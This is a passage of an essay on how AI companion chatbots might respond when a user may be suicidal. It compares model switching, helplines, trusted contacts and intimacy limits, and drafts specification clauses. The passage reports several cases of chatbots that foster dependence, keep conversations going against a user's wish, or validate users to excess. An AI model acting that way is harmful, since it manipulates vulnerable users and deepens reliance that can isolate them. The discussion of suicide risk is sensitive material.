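A company can also keep the character and change the model behind it. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer on the context before it answers. This would happen whichever model the user had selected. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system switches models one message at a time and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description extended the switch to any sensitive or emotional topic, a much wider trigger than acute distress.

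OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a second model, trained for safety work, that writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about worrying things a user said in earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the update increased safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 39%. The company did not give the starting rate, which could have risen from 70% to 97% or from 30% to 42%, for example.

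Switching to a safer model can produce better replies, but whether it separates the two roles depends on what the user notices. Dana expects a partner with a name, not a particular model. If the name, memory and manner stay the same, both models fill one role for her. As far as she can tell, her partner has started asking about her plans, and she will still expect her partner to keep the secret.

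If she does notice, she may feel that a stranger has replaced her partner. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed a man who had spent months building a romantic persona in ChatGPT. He said OpenAI had "lobotomized" her when it withdrew the underlying model, because she began telling him that they couldn't talk about certain things. Switching one message at a time could put Dana through this several times in a night, with her partner returning whenever the subject became less sensitive.

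An announced switch would come closer to creating two roles. The companion would introduce the second model without pleading with Dana to stay, and the second model would have its own name and explain its duties. Dana would then know that she was talking to something that would not keep her secret, but she might feel that her partner had passed her on to someone else.

### Users who separate the roles themselves

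*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, September 2026) reports interviews with 17 Americans aged 20 to 25 about how AI should help people cope with difficult emotions. One participant, a 23-year-old man, had created a therapist persona to keep professional support apart from his other chats. With that character, he said, "I'll only stick to professional conversations."

He had made two roles out of one chatbot by giving it two characters, which is the reverse of hiding two models behind one name. His arrangement has an advantage over a company's crisis switch because he chose the boundary himself and could do so while calm.

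But only his own habits maintain the boundary. His therapist persona, like Sophie Rottenberg's "Harry", has no duty to act. A crisis may also begin late at night in a chat with a different character. If the characters do not share information, one may hear about a lost job and another about sleepless nights, and neither will have enough information to recognize the danger. The characters could share safety summaries, but this would breach the separation that the user deliberately created.

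Liu and Ishfaq see such arrangements as work that chatbots have shifted onto users. One woman had to explain her triggers to the chatbot before discussing her problem, so that it would not suggest things that made her feel worse. People in acute distress are least able to do this. The researchers suggest that products give users clear ways to enter and leave different kinds of support, and control over what each one remembers. They recruited only people with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, so the interviews cannot show whether a self-made boundary would hold in a suicidal crisis.

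### Bringing in a helpline or a chosen person

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told Psychiatric Times (2025) that chatbots should act less like therapists and more like bridges to human support. Most existing referrals go no further than a phone number. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* explains that users may see a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", and that OpenAI takes no part in any conversation with the helpline. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, the helpline has no information about what the user told Claude. This protects the user's privacy, but it means someone like Dana would have to start again with a stranger. ChatGPT recommended 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, and NPR reports that it is unclear whether she contacted the line.

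In a warm handoff, one helper connects the person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. As far as they knew in February 2026, no AI company connected people at risk of suicide directly to human support.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief message with the general reason and a link to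 expert advice, but no transcript.

This addresses the problem of secrecy better than any other existing approach, because the user has agreed to the alert in advance and hears about it before it goes out. The reviewers also provide some of the outside judgement that Gottlieb wanted from a colleague and that a companion normally lacks.

However, the feature helps only people who know about it. An NPR reporter asked her editor and several other users, and none had received notice of it (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). A colleague who opened a new account did not see it mentioned either. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. It also said that adoption had been good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide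 prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that offering the feature to everyone before an emergency would be ideal.

People who have been suicidal seem to want to choose a contact while they are thinking clearly, according to focus groups that Whiteside and her colleagues held with members of their peer support programme. But the psychologist Jennifer Lockman warned that people who believe they are a burden may be reluctant to involve anyone. A feature that lets users nominate a contact may therefore attract mainly those who already accept help from others. Someone whose AI companion has become their only confidant may have nobody to nominate.

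### Limiting intimacy from the start

Before any crisis occurs, a company can limit how close its product becomes to a user, based on the user's age, the subject or the length of a session. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, and OpenAI bars its models from playing romantic roles with teenagers. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes its companion app as strictly for adults. Companies rarely extend such limits to adults. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes* reports that OpenAI, while improving ChatGPT's responses to distress, reaffirmed its plan to let adults generate erotic content. However, ChatGPT does sometimes suggest a break after long use.

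A milder approach is to train a model to discourage exclusive attachment. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update had led to about 80% fewer replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance. In its example, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to the good things people give, not to replace them. The estimate covers ChatGPT's replies, not whether users became less attached.

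Rules against romance also miss much of the intimacy between people and AI systems. All 18 people in Vecchione and colleagues' study used general assistants, and most had started with tasks such as schoolwork or planning before gradually confiding in them. One said she noticed this change only when she asked herself why a conversation had upset her so much. Young users can often get around age limits by lying about their age.

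People who are already attached to a chatbot lose something when a limit is introduced later. When young people's access to chatbots changed in late 2025, California's health department took the sensible precaution of publicising 988 and other sources of support, as described in AACYF's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth*. Time limits need an exception for emergencies, or they will do to others what Claude's message limit did to Hepburn.

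Dana would probably have had less to lose by being honest with a less intimate companion, but she might also have told it less. The table uses Kitchener's three concerns to compare the conflicts that remain under each design.

| Design | Incompatible expectations | Divided loyalty | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in character | User still expects a partner's secrecy | Referral competes with the relationship | Character's influence can help or block a referral |
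| Speaks plainly as an AI | Clearer, but a shock without warning | Less pressure to please the user | Company changes the relationship on its own |
| Another model takes over | Unchanged if the switch is silent | Lower if training does not reward attachment | User may not know about the switch |
| Helpline or chosen contact | Lowest if the user agreed beforehand | Outsiders gain nothing from a longer chat | User picks the contact, company decides on the alert |
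| Limits intimacy | Fewer arise | Company gives up some engagement | User depends on it less, but did not set the limit |

Early limits and a chosen contact do best, largely because the company can arrange both before the crisis. But neither provides a reply when someone writes that they want to die. For that reply, the best option is probably a companion that keeps its usual voice, suspends the fiction and is backed by a safer model.

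### Why most alarms would be false

Every design except limits on intimacy depends on detecting danger, and most alarms from even a very good detector will be false. Suppose a companion has a million weekly users and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are in danger. A detector that catches 95% of them will raise 1,425 true alarms and miss 75 people. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it will raise 9,985 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eight will be correct, because users who are not in danger outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one.

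The accuracy figures are invented, but no company can avoid the problem. At ChatGPT's scale, the same rates would produce about nine million false alarms a week.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. If the companion asks a caring question or shows a helpline number, nearly 10,000 people see it unnecessarily, and most of them lose a few seconds. Anthropic deliberately shows its banner to people who are writing fiction about suicide or are worried about somebody else. A hard stop does much more harm because it ends thousands of harmless conversations and also cuts off the 1,425 people who most need a reply. Messages to relatives would frighten almost 10,000 families a week for no reason, and sending the police would be worse.

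A second check makes the alarms much more reliable. Suppose the companion asks directly about suicide, human reviewers read the answers, and together these steps confirm 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 1,280 true alarms and 500 false ones would remain, so roughly seven in ten would be correct. But the check would also miss more than 140 people who were in danger. They should still receive the gentle response, so it makes sense to start it at the first alarm and reserve drastic steps for confirmed cases.

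Even a confirmed alarm shows only that someone appears to be in danger now. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* points out that no assessment is good at predicting who will attempt suicide. A product also needs a way to get help that does not depend on detection, for the 75 people the software missed. Replika has offered a "Get Help" button above the text box, with "I am in crisis" among its options.

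### Draft clauses for a specification

Five clauses could combine these points with the fixed rules already proposed for model specifications:

1. At the outset, and again when the user begins to confide in it, the companion explains what it will do if it believes their life is in danger, who may read their messages, whom the company may contact and what it cannot do. It invites the user to name a trusted person.
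2. The companion makes no promise of secrecy about a danger to life and no false promise of help.
3. When a life may be at risk, the safeguarding duty prevails over the persona, over any instruction that protects the persona and over the aim of continuing the relationship. The companion may keep its name and warmth but suspends romance and fiction. It asks before it acts, and takes stronger steps only on stronger evidence.
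4. When the companion hands over, it says who comes next and what they will know. It offers to draft a short summary that the user can edit and send, and it stays until a person has answered. No usage limit or blocked reply may end the conversation.
5. Afterwards, the companion mentions what happened, asks again about suicide and finds out whether the user got help. It never acts hurt, and it supports a user who wants to talk to it less.

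Some products already give part of the opening explanation. Before users can chat, the companion app Daydream (2026) makes them acknowledge that it is an AI and no substitute for therapy or crisis support. Users also need to know what the character will do.

Under these clauses, Dana would have learned in her first week that her companion could not keep secret a danger to her life. When she began to confide in it, the companion would have reminded her of this and suggested her sister as a trusted contact. She might well have agreed, because she was not in crisis that evening.

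Eight months later, she writes that this is their last talk. The companion drops the romance but keeps its usual voice, and asks whether she is thinking about killing herself. If she meant that she was deleting the app, she has only had to answer one awkward question. If she says she has decided how to kill herself, the companion reminds her what it told her at the start, explains that reviewers may notify her sister, and helps her write to her sister first.

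If Dana does not open the app the next evening, the companion could send one short message, provided she had agreed to that earlier. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, an American suicide prevention charity, recommends this kind of contact 24 to 72 hours after a crisis.

The clauses do not settle every case. Dana might have named her sister in the spring and removed her that afternoon, as OpenAI's feature would allow. The company should probably respect the removal and not alert the sister, since people would stop naming contacts if they could not control the list. But the companion should treat the removal as a warning sign and ask about it. If Dana had never named anyone, she would still have an honest companion and a helpline number under the clauses, but nobody would come to her door unless she agreed to contact someone.

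### Whether crisis replies come too late

Vecchione and colleagues would say that clauses like these address the problem too late. They followed 18 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support, through interviews, focus groups and, for eight of them, a four-week diary. They argue that by the time a crisis message appears, the product may already have deepened the user's reliance, reinforced a one-sided view of their problems and taken the place of other people. They think companies should be accountable more for the design and incentives that produce this reliance than for individual replies in a crisis.

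Their participants described products that were hard to leave. One told a chatbot to stop asking questions, and it still sent the last message. The diaries recorded sessions of up to four hours. The researchers want companies to build in stopping points, scale back long or repetitive conversations and treat dependence as a safety failure. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, written for the same research institute, Oduro (2026) sees a similar gap between how people use chatbots and state laws on notices and crisis protocols.

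The study is better evidence that design encourages reliance than that reliance leads to crises. It was small, and the researchers excluded anyone in acute distress. They also acknowledge that they began the study believing existing AI governance was inadequate. Many participants had turned to chatbots because therapy cost too much or because they didn't want to wear out their friends, and a better chatbot wouldn't change either of those reasons. Even with the most restrained assistant, some people would still say on their first evening using it that they wanted to die, and the assistant would need to respond well.

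But the objection does point to a weakness in the draft clauses. A company could explain its limits, refuse to keep dangerous secrets and hand users over well, yet still reward staff for making conversations longer. The duty to support users who want to talk less is the most likely to cost the company money, and outsiders would find it hard to check. Vecchione and colleagues propose that companies report how long handoffs take, how often alarms are wrong or missed, and what signs of dependence came before a crisis. In Dana's case, that record would have to start in the weeks when she stopped seeing her friends.

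Companies could also refuse to release a model that makes dependence worse. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation, and later admitted it had not treated the problem as a reason to block the launch. Its newer tests for emotional reliance will protect people like Dana only if a bad result can delay a product that users enjoy.
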